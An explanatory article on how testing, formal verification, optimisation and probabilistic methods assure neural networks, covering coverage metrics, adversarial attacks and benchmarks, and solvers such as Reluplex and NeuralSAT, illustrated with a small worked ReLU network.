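# How formal verification, optimisation, probabilistic verification and testing assure neural networks

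## What does it mean to assure a neural network?

A neural network is a function that turns one list of numbers into another, and training on examples determines its exact form. Engineers use neural networks to recognise traffic signs, read medical scans and, in a well-known family of research networks, keep unmanned aircraft clear of other traffic. Assuring a network means building justified confidence, based on evidence and argument, that it meets stated requirements. Much of the evidence comes from four families of methods: testing, formal verification, optimisation and probabilistic verification. They produce different kinds of results, and a reader who confuses these can easily overestimate how safe a network is.

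### What a network computes

A network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. A neuron takes the numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed non-linear function. One of the most popular choices is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero: ReLU(u) = max(u, 0). A neuron is active when its sum is positive and inactive otherwise. In a classifier, the last layer has one output per label, and the label with the largest output is the network's decision. Training adjusts the weights and biases step by step to reduce the error on a set of examples.

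The ReLU makes assurance hard because it makes the network piecewise linear, and each pattern of active and inactive neurons can have a different linear function. Without the ReLU, any number of layers would reduce to a single linear function, whose largest value over a box of inputs is easy to compute from its coefficients.

A network small enough to work through by hand will serve as the running example. Its two inputs, x1 and x2, each lie between −1 and 1, and it computes

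- h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
- h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
- y = h1 + h2

The weights are all 1 or −1 and the biases are zero. The first layer and the square of inputs match a worked example in *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023). The network in that example has a second hidden layer and two outputs.

At the input (0.5, 0.25), the two sums are 0.75 and 0.25, so both neurons are active and y = 1. At (−0.5, 1), the sums are 0.5 and −1.5, so the second neuron is inactive and y = 0.5. The requirement on this network will always be that y is at most t, for various values of t. If t is 0.8, the first point violates the requirement. If t is 1.5, both points satisfy it, but the infinitely many other points in the square remain unexamined.

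### Why inspecting the code is not enough

Much of the assurance for conventional safety-critical software comes from how it is built. Huang (2022), in *Towards Certification of Deep Learning*, describes this kind of assurance as an account of the development processes that should be in place, with evidence that the developers followed them. Under DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, developers trace every requirement down to the code and every piece of code back up to a requirement. A reviewer can then read the code and check that it meets the requirement.

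This chain is incomplete for a neural network. In a comparison with aviation certification, *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) points out that a network's behaviour lies in its training process and weights, neither of which a requirements document specifies, so there is no detailed design to trace. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) attributes the shortcomings of DO-178 to the same shift from requirements-driven to data-driven development.

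The code itself is generic arithmetic. If training had put a weight of 3 where the running example has a 1, y would be a different function, but the program that multiplies, adds and applies the ReLU would be the same. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) found that, for most of the networks tested, a single randomly picked input executed 100% of the code while activating fewer than 10% of the neurons. Full code coverage is therefore less informative for a neural network than for ordinary software, where achieving it takes some work.

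A reviewer learns little more by reading the weights. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) observes that a variable in a conventional program usually stands for something, such as an altitude or a speed, whereas neurons have no such clear meaning. The running example is deterministic once training has fixed its weights, but nobody wrote down the rule it follows. Anyone who wants to know what the network does over a range of inputs therefore has to analyse the function itself.

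### Specifications and robustness

Analysing a neural network requires a precise specification, which pairs a condition on the input with a condition on the output. A network N satisfies the specification if every input that meets the input condition gives an output that meets the output condition. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) writes these conditions as Φ and Ψ, so Ψ(N(x)) must hold for every x for which Φ(x) holds. In the running example, Φ restricts x1 and x2 to the interval from −1 to 1, and Ψ is "y is at most t". A counterexample is an input that meets Φ but whose output violates Ψ, such as (0.5, 0.25) when t = 0.8.

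A verifier is a program that tries to prove or refute a specification for a given network. It usually negates the output condition and looks for an input in the square with y > t. Such an input is a counterexample, and showing that none exists proves the specification. Many verifiers read their specifications in a common file format, VNN-LIB, which lists constraints on inputs and outputs and leaves the network in a separate file. The first version had no formal definition, and tools came to accept incompatible variants of it. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) supplies the missing syntax and semantics.

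Most research concerns one type of specification, local robustness, which requires the network's decision to be the same for all inputs within a stated distance of a reference input. These inputs form the perturbation region, whose shape depends on how distance is defined. Under the L∞ distance, which is the largest change in any single coordinate, the region of radius 0.1 around (0.5, 0.25) is a square in which x1 runs from 0.4 to 0.6 and x2 from 0.15 to 0.35. Under the Euclidean distance it is a disc. For an image with thousands of pixels, an L∞ region allows a slight change to every pixel at once. The whole input square of the running example is an L∞ region of radius 1 around the origin. If we label outputs of at most t "low" and greater outputs "high", the specification requires the label "low" throughout the square.

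*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) defines an error of a network as a disagreement with a human judge. Researchers can't write a human judge into a specification, so they define these regions by distance, assuming that a person would give two very close inputs the same label. This works tolerably for faint noise on a photograph, but less well for rain or fog, which change many pixels a great deal without changing the correct label.

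A robust classifier can also be wrong. One that gave every input the same label would be perfectly robust but useless. Kwiatkowska and Zhang rule this out by requiring the classifier to give the true label throughout the region. This requirement can be applied only when somebody knows the true label of the reference input.

Global robustness requires stability across the whole input space, rather than only around one reference input. A common form requires that any two inputs within a distance ε of each other give outputs that differ by at most δ. It limits the difference in outputs instead of requiring identical labels because any classifier that uses more than one label has a boundary with arbitrarily close inputs on either side. Kwiatkowska and Zhang describe a fairness requirement of this form, under which any two sufficiently similar people must receive nearly the same score. Because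 such a property compares two runs of the network, *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) treats it as a separate problem from local robustness. The first version of VNN-LIB could describe only one run, so to compare two, users first had to merge copies of the network into a single model.

### Sound, complete and likely

A verifier can return one of three answers, which *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) codes as 1 for a proof, −1 for a counterexample and 0 for an inconclusive run. A method is sound if it never reports that a property holds when it does not. It is complete if, given enough time, it always decides whether the property holds. Soundness alone is not enough, since a program that always answered "inconclusive" would be sound but useless. According to *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025), complete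 verifiers struggle with deep networks because their running time can grow exponentially, and incomplete ones struggle because their approximations are too coarse to prove properties that may well be true.

Neither word takes account of how often an input turns up. For that one needs the operational profile, the probability distribution of the inputs that a system meets in use. If Op(x) is the density of that distribution and I(x) is 1 when the network fails on x and 0 when it does not, the failure probability is

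λ = ∫ I(x) Op(x) dx

that is, the share of the profile that falls on failing inputs. Bensalem and colleagues use a version of this quantity in which failing means misclassifying, and equate it with the probability of failure on demand in IEC 61508, a general standard for functional safety. In the running example, inputs spread evenly over the square and inputs clustered near one corner can give quite different values of λ for the same t. A proof that y never exceeds t would hold under both.

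### Four questions

Each family of methods answers a question of its own about the same specification.

| Method | Question | Form of the answer for "y is at most t" |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Can a search find a failure? | An input with y > t, or a list of inputs that all complied |
| Formal verification | Is there any failure? | A proof for the whole square, a counterexample, or no verdict |
| Optimisation | How bad is the worst case? | A number that y never exceeds on the square |
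| Probabilistic verification | How likely is a failure? | A bound on the chance that y > t under a stated distribution |

When the bound in the last row comes from random samples, it has a confidence level, which is the probability, over the samples taken, that the procedure gives a true bound. This is separate from the failure probability, and a result must include both.

The families overlap a good deal. Knowing the exact maximum of y answers the verification question for every t, and many verifiers work by computing bounds on the output. For example, a verifier can prove local robustness by showing that the true label's output stays above all the others. Much of testing is also optimisation. An attack searches for a counterexample by pushing the output towards the forbidden range, usually guided by gradients. Some robustness certificates rely on sampling. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026)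 favours statistical certification because it needs no access to a model's internals and scales to very large models, but acknowledges that this approach gives up exact certainty and depends on how well the samples are chosen.

Researchers also disagree on the labels. In his 2022 lecture, Huang listed global optimisation, statistical evaluation and coverage-guided testing all under "verification". In an earlier survey, Huang and colleagues warned that their own categories might not be strictly separate, and sorted verification techniques by the guarantee they give, from a definite yes or no, through bounds on one or both sides, to a statement of probability. Sorting by guarantee is more useful, since one can ask which of the four questions a method's result answers, whatever the method is called.

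### Where the comparison comes from

The pressure for guarantees goes back to 2013, when two groups, one around Christian Szegedy and the other around Battista Biggio, described what are now called adversarial examples. These are ordinary inputs altered slightly, often imperceptibly, so that a trained model gets them wrong. Kwiatkowska and Zhang, who cite both papers, reproduce a dashboard-camera image in which turning a single pixel green changes the classification of a traffic light from red to green. They call the example somewhat artificial, but it shows why the discovery was unsettling. Networks with excellent scores on randomly chosen test images failed on slightly altered versions of those images, so a high average score was little evidence of how a network would behave near any one input. The weakness remains after a decade of work. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally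 Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, still begin by observing that minor perturbations often cause networks to misclassify, and *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) adds that systems that withstand known attacks often fail against new ones.

Surveys then began to compare the remedies. A review by Huang and colleagues, which first appeared in 2018 and reached a journal in 2020, covered 202 papers. It presented testing as a complement to verification that needs less computation and can handle state-of-the-art networks, but gives no proof. In 2023 Kwiatkowska and Zhang similarly contrasted exact methods with faster approximate ones and with statistical estimates that may be unsound yet good enough for many applications. Huang had concluded in 2022 that no single tool or method can certify deep learning, and the workshop report gives reasons.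 Testing offers no guarantee and lacks an adequate measure of when to stop. Formal verification scales badly and often cannot handle properties that no formula defines, such as whether a picture shows a pedestrian. Probabilistic methods can miss rare events and depend on an assumed distribution of inputs. Bensalem and colleagues go further and argue that existing work cannot deliver provable guarantees for learning-enabled systems at all. They would use testing and verification to find and repair faults, and base the final claim on statistics. Their claim about guarantees does not hold for every network, since a complete verifier can settle the running example. It is far more plausible for large networks in open environments, where the gaps in each method are widest and combining all four may still not close them all.

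## What can testing find, and what does a pass show?

Engineers usually test a network first, because testing only involves running it on chosen inputs and checking the outputs. An input that fails is a counterexample to the property being tested, while a pass shows only that the property held for that input. Any wider conclusion depends on how the tester chose the input.

### Finding faults and estimating reliability

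Testers can find faults by looking for the inputs most likely to fail, but to estimate reliability they must draw inputs at random from the operational profile, so that the share of failures in the sample estimates the failure probability. The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes a similar split among methods for reducing the amount of labelling. Some pick a small subset of the unlabelled data to estimate accuracy. Others rank the data by how likely the network is to get each input wrong, so that people label the likely errors first.

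In the running example, let t be 1.98. The output exceeds 1.98 only in a thin strip along the right-hand edge of the square, where x1 is close to 1. The strip covers about 0.5% of the square, so 100 tests drawn uniformly at random all pass with probability 0.995^100, or about 60%. When they all pass, statistics can give an upper bound on the failure rate, but the fault goes undetected. A search guided by gradients finds it from 75% of starting points. The failure rate in use is still 0.5% if inputs are spread evenly over the square, because the 75% measures only how often the search succeeds.

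### Following the gradient

The standard search is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Where training adjusts the weights to reduce the error, an attack leaves them alone, computes how the error changes with the input (the gradient), and adjusts the input to increase the error. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, state the problem in a form equivalent to this:

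maximise L(N(x + δ), c) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here x is the original input, δ the change to it, c the correct label and ε the radius of the perturbation region. The loss L is a number that grows as the network's output moves away from the correct label. For an L∞ region, the search runs as follows:

1. Start at a random point in the region.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to each input coordinate.
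3. Move each coordinate by a fixed step, up if its gradient is positive and down if it is negative.
4. If a coordinate has left the region, put it back on the nearest edge. This is the projection.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the output violates the condition or the budget runs out, then try another starting point.

In the running example, the search tries to increase y over the whole square. At (0.5, 0.25) both neurons are active, so y = 2x1 and the gradient is (2, 0). With a step of 0.1, x1 reaches 1 after five steps, where y = 2. At (−0.5, 1) only the first neuron is active and the gradient is (1, 1). The projection holds x2 at 1 while x1 increases, and after 15 steps the search reaches the corner (1, 1), where y = 2. Any search that moves at all reaches y = 2 within 20 steps, whereas 20 random tests would find a violation only about 10% of the time.

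Some searches never leave their starting point. Where x1 is below −|x2|, both neurons are inactive, so y is 0, the gradient is zero and step 3 changes nothing. This flat part is a quarter of the square. A search that starts at the exact centre also stays there, because both sums are zero and standard software takes the slope of the ReLU at zero to be zero. Random restarts solve the problem here, since five starting points all land in the flat quarter only about 0.1% of the time. In a large network, nobody knows how much of the region is flat or how many lesser peaks a search could get stuck on. If a search finds nothing, there may be nothing to find, or the search may have stalled.

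### Testing without knowing the right answer

A program can check whether y is at most 1.98, but not whether a steering angle is right for a road photograph that nobody has labelled. Metamorphic testing instead compares the outputs on related inputs. The tester states a relation that should hold between them, such as "a slight change in brightness should hardly change the steering angle", and looks for pairs that break it. The *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* survey describes DeepTest, a tool for self-driving systems that tolerates an error on the altered image of up to λ times the mean squared error on the originals. The tester sets λ, and a small value flags harmless variation while a large one misses real faults.

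The running example has such a relation, because changing the sign of x2 swaps the two neurons and should leave y unchanged. The inputs (0.5, 0.25) and (0.5, −0.25) both give 1. If training had put a weight of 3 on x2 in the first neuron, the outputs would be 1.5 and 0.75, and the test would expose a fault without anyone knowing the correct value. If training had instead doubled every weight in the first layer, both outputs would be twice the correct value but would still agree, so testing more such pairs could not reveal the fault.

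Differential testing compares the outputs of several networks on the same input. DeepXplore, a tool built by Pei and colleagues, searches for images on which similarly trained networks disagree, since at least one of them must then be wrong. When engineers compress a network to run on cheaper hardware, they can also use this method to check the compressed version against the original. The method misses any mistake that all the networks share.

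### Coverage as a measure of testing

None of these searches has a natural end. Software testers have long decided when to stop by measuring coverage, such as the share of a program's statements that the tests execute. Incomplete coverage shows that part of the program is untested, but full coverage does not prove the program correct. DeepXplore introduced neuron coverage for networks, which is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold on at least one test. Huang and colleagues liken it to statement coverage.

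Reported neuron coverage varies widely. Pei and colleagues found that all 10,000 test images of handwritten digits in the MNIST collection covered between 57.7% and 83.6% of the neurons in three networks. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (Sekhon and Fleming, 2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs covered nearly all neurons. Coverage depends heavily on the activation threshold. In the eight networks that Harel-Canada and colleagues studied, unaltered test images covered an average of 85.6% of neurons at a threshold of 0 and 1.2% at a threshold of 0.75, with outputs scaled to run from 0 to 1. In the running example, the input (0.5, 0.25) activates both neurons, so a single test gives 100% coverage, but the network outputs y = 1 and the test doesn't reveal the fault.

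Finer criteria followed, many of them from a project called DeepGauge. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, define the main ones:

- k-multisection coverage divides the range of outputs that each neuron produced on the training data into k sections, and counts the sections that the tests reach.
- Neuron boundary coverage counts the regions above and below that range, and strong neuron activation coverage only those above it.
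- Top-k coverage is the share of neurons that have been among the k most active in their layer on at least one test.

Suppose that each neuron in the running example produced outputs from 0 to 2 on its training data. With k = 10, the top section starts at 1.8. The input (0.92, 0.92) puts the first neuron in that section and gives y = 1.84, so a set of tests can cover every section without a violation. With k = 100, the top section starts at 1.98, and any input that reaches it violates the requirement. Finer coverage would therefore expose the fault, but only because a section edge happens to coincide with t.

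Another measure is adapted from modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC, which engineers use for avionics software. MC/DC requires tests showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) describes the version for neural networks, which applies to pairs of neurons in adjacent layers. Under its sign-sign version, two tests cover a pair if the first neuron switches between active and inactive between them, the others in its layer do not, and the neuron in the next layer also switches. The inputs (−0.5, 1), (−0.5, −1) and (−1, 0.5) achieve this for both hidden neurons of the running example, and the largest output among them is 0.5. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) provides DNNCov, a tool that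 reports all of these measures for a given network.

### Does coverage track faults?

Coverage is a sensible stopping rule only if test sets with higher coverage find more faults. Early work suggested that they did. In *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2019) argued that the faults credited to coverage more likely came from the adversarial search that accompanied it, because adversarial examples lie all over the finely divided space that these criteria define. According to Yang and colleagues, a study by Yan and others also found coverage-driven test generation less effective than gradient-based attacks.

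Harel-Canada and colleagues tested this on a larger scale. They raised neuron coverage in two attacks, PGD and Carlini-Wagner, by adding a term that rewards spreading activity evenly across a layer. They generated 2,095 test suites of 100 images each and correlated coverage with the attack's success rate, their measure of defects found. Of 64 combinations of network, attack and threshold, 33 showed a negative correlation and only 2 a strong positive one, both for the same network under the same attack. Higher coverage also tended to go with less natural images. Some of this may come from the design, since the added term interferes with the attack's own objective. Average success fell from 65% without the term to 35% at its heaviest weight. The result is therefore stronger evidence against generating tests to raise coverage than against measuring coverage afterwards. The researchers say they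 do not consider neuron coverage useless.

Training a network for higher neuron coverage does not help much against adversarial attacks. Piat, Fadili and Jurie (2023), in *Exploring the Connection between Neuron Coverage and Adversarial Robustness in DNN Classifiers*, trained networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Rewarding coverage during training raised accuracy under the PGD attack from 13% to 28%, while training on PGD-generated examples raised it to 71%.

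Adding adversarial examples to a test set raises its coverage, but adding any new inputs may do the same. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, October 2026) checks for this with a control that many earlier experiments lacked. It takes 5,000 texts that a language model classified correctly and compares two altered sets of equal size, one in which the alterations changed the model's answer and one in which they didn't. Across seven criteria, the alterations that changed the answer added only 0.32% more coverage than those that didn't. For neuron boundary coverage in decoder-only models, the type behind most chatbots, the increases were 0.221 and 0.216 respectively. Coverage worked better as a measure of variety, ranking test sets in the expected order in 26 of 33 configurations.

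That expected order is disputed. It assumes that thousands of slightly altered copies of a few originals are less varied than thousands of distinct originals. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, found that on CIFAR-10, noisy copies of 100 random images produced almost the same spread of neuron activity as the full test set, even though the copies look like duplicates to a person.

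Their main target is NLC, a 2023 criterion that measures how widely the outputs of a layer's neurons vary, individually and together. If two tests give a neuron the values 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding tests with the values 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, so the score falls even though there are more tests. NLC's designers proposed ignoring any test that lowers the score, but the score then depends on the order of the tests. Shuffling the same images changed the score by up to 10.42%.

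Kim and colleagues also argue that coverage and the power to reveal faults are separate properties, because a set of edge cases can expose many faults while covering little. They prefer to judge test sets by mutation testing, in which researchers plant artificial faults in copies of a network and count how many copies a test set distinguishes from the original. In their trial with 101 such mutants, the ordinary CIFAR-10 test set detected 44. A set of adversarially altered images that left the network's answers unchanged detected 46. The difference is small, but it contradicts the ranking by the designers of NLC, who had rated such a set as weaker.

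Defenders of test-set measures reply that some of them work. *TEASMA* (2023) reports accurately predicting how many faults a test set will detect from mutation scores and two newer kinds of coverage. One compares the network's internal activity on each test with its activity on the training data, and the other uses only the inputs. *New Formulation of DNN Statistical Mutation Killing for Ensuring Monotonicity* (2025) cites a comparison in which one type of mutation score correlated most strongly with fault detection. None of these measures simply counts active neurons, so the results give little support for neuron coverage. High coverage is weak evidence that few faults remain, though low coverage can still alert a tester to a narrow set of inputs.

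### How much a survived attack is worth

A network can survive a strong attack without being robust, though around 2018 many researchers treated survival as good evidence of robustness. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. All nine were claimed to be robust against an attacker with full access to the network. Seven worked by obfuscating the gradient that attacks follow, often unintentionally. Some used operations that have no useful gradient, some added randomness, and some ran so many computations in sequence that the gradient vanished or exploded. New attacks broke six of the seven completely, reducing accuracy to 0% for four, 5% for one and 9% for another. They partly broke the seventh, reducing its accuracy to 55%.

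The running example shows how such a defence can mislead. Suppose a designer rounds each input to the nearest 0.1 before it enters the network. A tiny change to the input now almost never changes the output, so the gradient is zero nearly everywhere and PGD stays where it starts. PGD now succeeds from only 2.5% of starting points, down from 75%, and those points already violate the requirement. But failures are five times as common as before, because every x1 above 0.95 now rounds to 1 and gives y = 2.

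Athalye and colleagues defeat this type of defence by running the network with the rounding in place but computing the gradient as if the rounding were absent, so the search can climb as it did before. They also list signs that an attack is failing even though counterexamples exist: random sampling finds counterexamples that a gradient attack misses, a single large step works better than many small ones, or an attack with no limit on the size of the change sometimes fails. The rounded network shows the first sign, since 100 random inputs would include a violation 92% of the time.

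One response was to standardise the attack. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, combined four attacks into AutoAttack. Two are versions of PGD that set their own step size and maximise different losses. FAB searches for the smallest change that alters the decision, and Square Attack uses random search without gradients. An input counts as robust only if all four fail on it. Variety helps because some defences stop one attack but not another, and because attacks with similar success rates often succeed on different inputs. Fixed settings prevent researchers from making their own defence look good with a badly tuned attack. AutoAttack remains a popular benchmark, according to *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026).

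RobustBench, a public leaderboard, runs AutoAttack on submitted models and also accepts results from attacks tailored to a particular defence. The table gives some of its CIFAR-10 results as of April 2026. The attacker may change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

| Model | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Accuracy under best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
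| Standard training | 94.78% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Top-ranked model | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| MeanSparse | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| Defence based on neural differential equations | 93.73% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 79.28% | 18.50% | 7.40% |
| Small network trained for verifiability | 44.73% | 32.64% | 32.64% |

The top-ranked model is about one percentage point less accurate on ordinary images than a model with standard training. Under attack, it still classifies nearly three quarters of the images correctly, while the standard model classifies none correctly, but the attacks find a failure on about a fifth of the images that it normally gets right. MeanSparse would rank first on AutoAttack alone, but further attacks moved it down to second, and the model based on differential equations lost seven points. Adversarial training, which trains a model on attack-generated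 examples, has withstood later attacks much better. The version that Athalye and colleagues measured at 47% in 2018 is still on the leaderboard, at 44.04%.

Each of these figures is an upper bound on the model's true robustness, because a better attack can lower it but not raise it. For the small network in the last row, RobustBench also lists a lower bound of 32.24%, the share of images that a verifier has proved safe from every permitted change. The network's true robustness therefore lies within a range of 0.4 points. For the top-ranked model, the leaderboard lists only the upper bound.

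## How does formal verification prove a property for every input?

Each test checks one input, so testing cannot cover a square that contains infinitely many points. A verifier can cover it because a ReLU network has finitely many patterns of active and inactive neurons and is linear within each one. Some verifiers search these patterns, while others compute a set guaranteed to contain every possible output. Many current tools do both.

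### One linear problem per pattern

The two neurons in the running example give four patterns. The diagonals of the input square divide it into quarters, and each quarter has its own pattern and its own formula for y.

| Quarter of the square | First neuron | Second neuron | Formula for y | Largest y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | active | active | 2x1 | 2 |
| Top | active | inactive | x1 + x2 | 2 |
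| Bottom | inactive | active | x1 − x2 | 2 |
| Left | inactive | inactive | 0 | 0 |

The largest value of y is 2, so the requirement that y is at most t holds exactly when t is 2 or more.

A verifier can reach the same result by linear programming, which either finds a point satisfying a list of linear equations and inequalities or shows that none exists. The list for each pattern contains the bounds on the inputs, the sign of each neuron's sum, the formula for y and the negated requirement, y > t. When t is 3, none of the four lists has a solution, so the requirement holds. When t is 1.98, three of them do, and every solution is a counterexample.

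Rounding errors aside, this procedure is both sound and complete. Urban and Miné (2021) note in *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* that no tool can decide for every program whether it is correct. A tool has to give up full automation, handle only some programs, or sometimes fail to prove a correct program correct. Verifiers for ReLU networks can be sound, complete and automatic because they handle only a simple kind of program. The difficulty is that the number of patterns can double with each added neuron, so a network with 300 neurons allows up to 2^300 patterns, or about 2 × 10^90.

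### How Reluplex avoids most of the patterns

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, presented a solver that leaves each ReLU undecided for as long as possible. Its name combines ReLU with simplex, the classic linear programming algorithm that it extends. Each neuron gets two variables, its sum s before the ReLU and its output h after it. The solver lets the two disagree for a while and then repairs them:

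1. Find values that satisfy all the linear constraints, ignoring the ReLUs.
2. If some h differs from max(s, 0), change one of the two so that they agree, then repair any linear constraint that the change has broken.
3. If the same ReLU keeps breaking (five times, in the experiments), split the problem into a case where the neuron is active and a case where it is inactive.
4. Stop when every constraint holds, which gives a counterexample, or when every case has ended in a contradiction, which gives a proof.

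Suppose t is 0.8 and the solver searches for an input with y of at least 0.9. All variables start at 0, so y is too small. Raising h1 to 0.9 corrects y but breaks the first ReLU, because s1 is still 0. Raising x1 to 0.9 brings s1 up to 0.9 and repairs that ReLU, but it also raises s2 to 0.9 while h2 is still 0. Raising h2 to 0.9 repairs the second ReLU and takes y to 1.8. All the constraints now hold, so the solver has found the counterexample (0.9, 0) without any splits.

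Proofs depend on bounds. Let t be 3. Neither h1 nor h2 can exceed 2, so y can exceed 3 only if both are greater than 1. Both neurons must then be active, which makes y equal to 2x1, and 2x1 is at most 2. This contradiction proves the requirement, again without a split. Larger networks need some splits, but each one tightens the bounds on other neurons and may fix them as active or inactive. Katz and colleagues often found that after splitting on about 10% of the neurons, the bounds settled the rest.

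They also compared Reluplex with general-purpose solvers on eight simple queries about aircraft networks with 300 neurons, with a four-hour limit per query. Gurobi, a commercial linear programming solver, answered three in about a second each, but ran out of time whenever it had to split a query into cases. Of four solvers for logical formulas with arithmetic, two answered two queries each and the other two answered none. Reluplex answered all eight, taking between 2 and 93 seconds.

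### Learning from conflicts

When a case ends in a contradiction, the solver can identify which earlier choices caused it. Reluplex uses this to backtrack further. If it has made eight nested splits and the contradiction follows from the fifth, it undoes the sixth, seventh and eighth at once. *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, 2023) presents NeuralSAT, a solver that also stores the cause as a new rule, called a learned clause. The idea comes from SAT solvers, which decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a logical formula.

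The worked example is a network with two hidden neurons whose output must not exceed 0. A first estimate shows only that the output is at most 1, so NeuralSAT assumes the second neuron is inactive. The output is then at most −1, which rules out a violation, and the solver records the clause "the second neuron is active". Under that clause, the first neuron's value is at least 0.5, so it must be active too. Linear programming then rules out a violation with both neurons active, which completes the proof. The solver did not have to examine the other three activation patterns separately.

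In a large network, a clause can save far more work. If a conflict shows that two particular neurons can't both be active, the resulting clause excludes a quarter of all activation patterns throughout the search. NeuralSAT also restarts from time to time, dropping its current guesses but keeping its clauses. On one hard benchmark, learning and restarts together raised the number of problems verified by 53%. Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, did not learn clauses when Duong and colleagues compared it with NeuralSAT, but it did use the set-based estimates described below.

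### Why the worst case stays hard

None of these techniques removes the exponential worst case. Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete, meaning it is as hard as a large class of problems with no known fast general method. The problem belongs to the class because a proposed counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it. They showed that it is as hard as the others by turning 3-SAT, a standard hard problem, into a question about a network.

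3-SAT asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list, where each clause has three parts, such as "a or b or not c". With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU can evaluate this clause:

1 − ReLU(1 − (a + b + (1 − c)))

The result is 1 if any part is true and 0 otherwise. A network with one such neuron per clause can add up the results, and the total equals the number of clauses only if all of them are satisfied. A verifier that decides whether the output can reach that total therefore solves the 3-SAT problem.

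The network's inputs can also take values between 0 and 1, which the construction has to exclude. For each input x, Katz and colleagues add the expression ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε), where ε is a small number, and require it to lie between 0 and ε. As printed, this requirement excludes nothing, because the expression lies in that range for every x from 0 to 1. Requiring the expression to equal ε fixes this, because it equals ε only when x is 0 or 1.

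The construction is also used to test verifiers. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe a benchmark of 100 random 3-SAT formulas encoded as ReLU networks. Half of the formulas can be satisfied, and the organisers know in advance which ones, so they can catch a verifier that gives a wrong answer.

Worst-case hardness is a poor guide to how hard a particular network is to verify. SAT solvers routinely solve large industrial problems despite the same theoretical limit, and networks trained for a task may be much easier to verify than networks built to encode logical puzzles.

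### Pushing sets through the layers

Set-based verifiers treat the whole input region as one object. Layer by layer, they compute a set that contains every combination of values the neurons can take. If the final set lies entirely within the allowed outputs, the property holds. The set may be an over-approximation, meaning it also contains values the network never produces, but the proof is still valid because the set includes all the real outputs. Urban and Miné place this idea within abstract interpretation, a theory from the late 1970s that also underlies Astrée, a tool that checks avionics software for run-time errors. The drawback is that over-approximation can cause false alarms, in which the set contains forbidden outputs but the network never produces them.

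Intervals are the simplest sets. In the running example, x1 and x2 range from −1 to 1, so both sums range from −2 to 2. The ReLU replaces negative values with 0, so h1 and h2 lie between 0 and 2, and their sum y lies between 0 and 4. The true maximum of y is 2, so the requirement with t = 3 holds, but the interval upper bound of 4 is too high to prove it. Interval arithmetic adds the maxima of h1 and h2 as if one input could produce both, but h1 reaches 2 only at (1, 1) and h2 only at (1, −1).

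Zonotopes preserve some of these connections. A zonotope describes each quantity as a centre plus multiples of shared terms, each of which varies between −1 and 1. Call the terms for the two inputs e1 and e2, so that the sums are e1 + e2 and e1 − e2. The ReLU bends at zero and a zonotope cannot, so the verifier encloses it in a sloping band. For a sum s between −2 and 2, the output lies between s/2 and s/2 + 1, which a new term e3 can express:

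h1 = (e1 + e2)/2 + 1/2 + e3/2

The second neuron has the same form, with e1 − e2 in place of e1 + e2 and another new term, e4. When the two are added, e2 cancels:

y = e1 + 1 + e3/2 + e4/2

This runs from −1 to 3, which is just enough to prove the requirement with t = 3 but would be inconclusive with t = 2.5. The lower end is also one unit too low, because y is never negative.

Star sets add linear constraints on the shared terms, which lets them represent any convex shape with flat sides. They can be exact if the verifier splits the set in two whenever a neuron's sum could have either sign. It leaves the positive part unchanged and sets the neuron's output to zero in the other. The running example ends with four sets, one for each pattern, which together give exactly the outputs from 0 to 2. The verifier is therefore still working through the patterns, but only those that occur in the region.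 The number of sets can still grow exponentially. To avoid this, the verifier can keep a single set and enclose the ReLU between straight lines, a form of linear relaxation, but the result is then an over-approximation.

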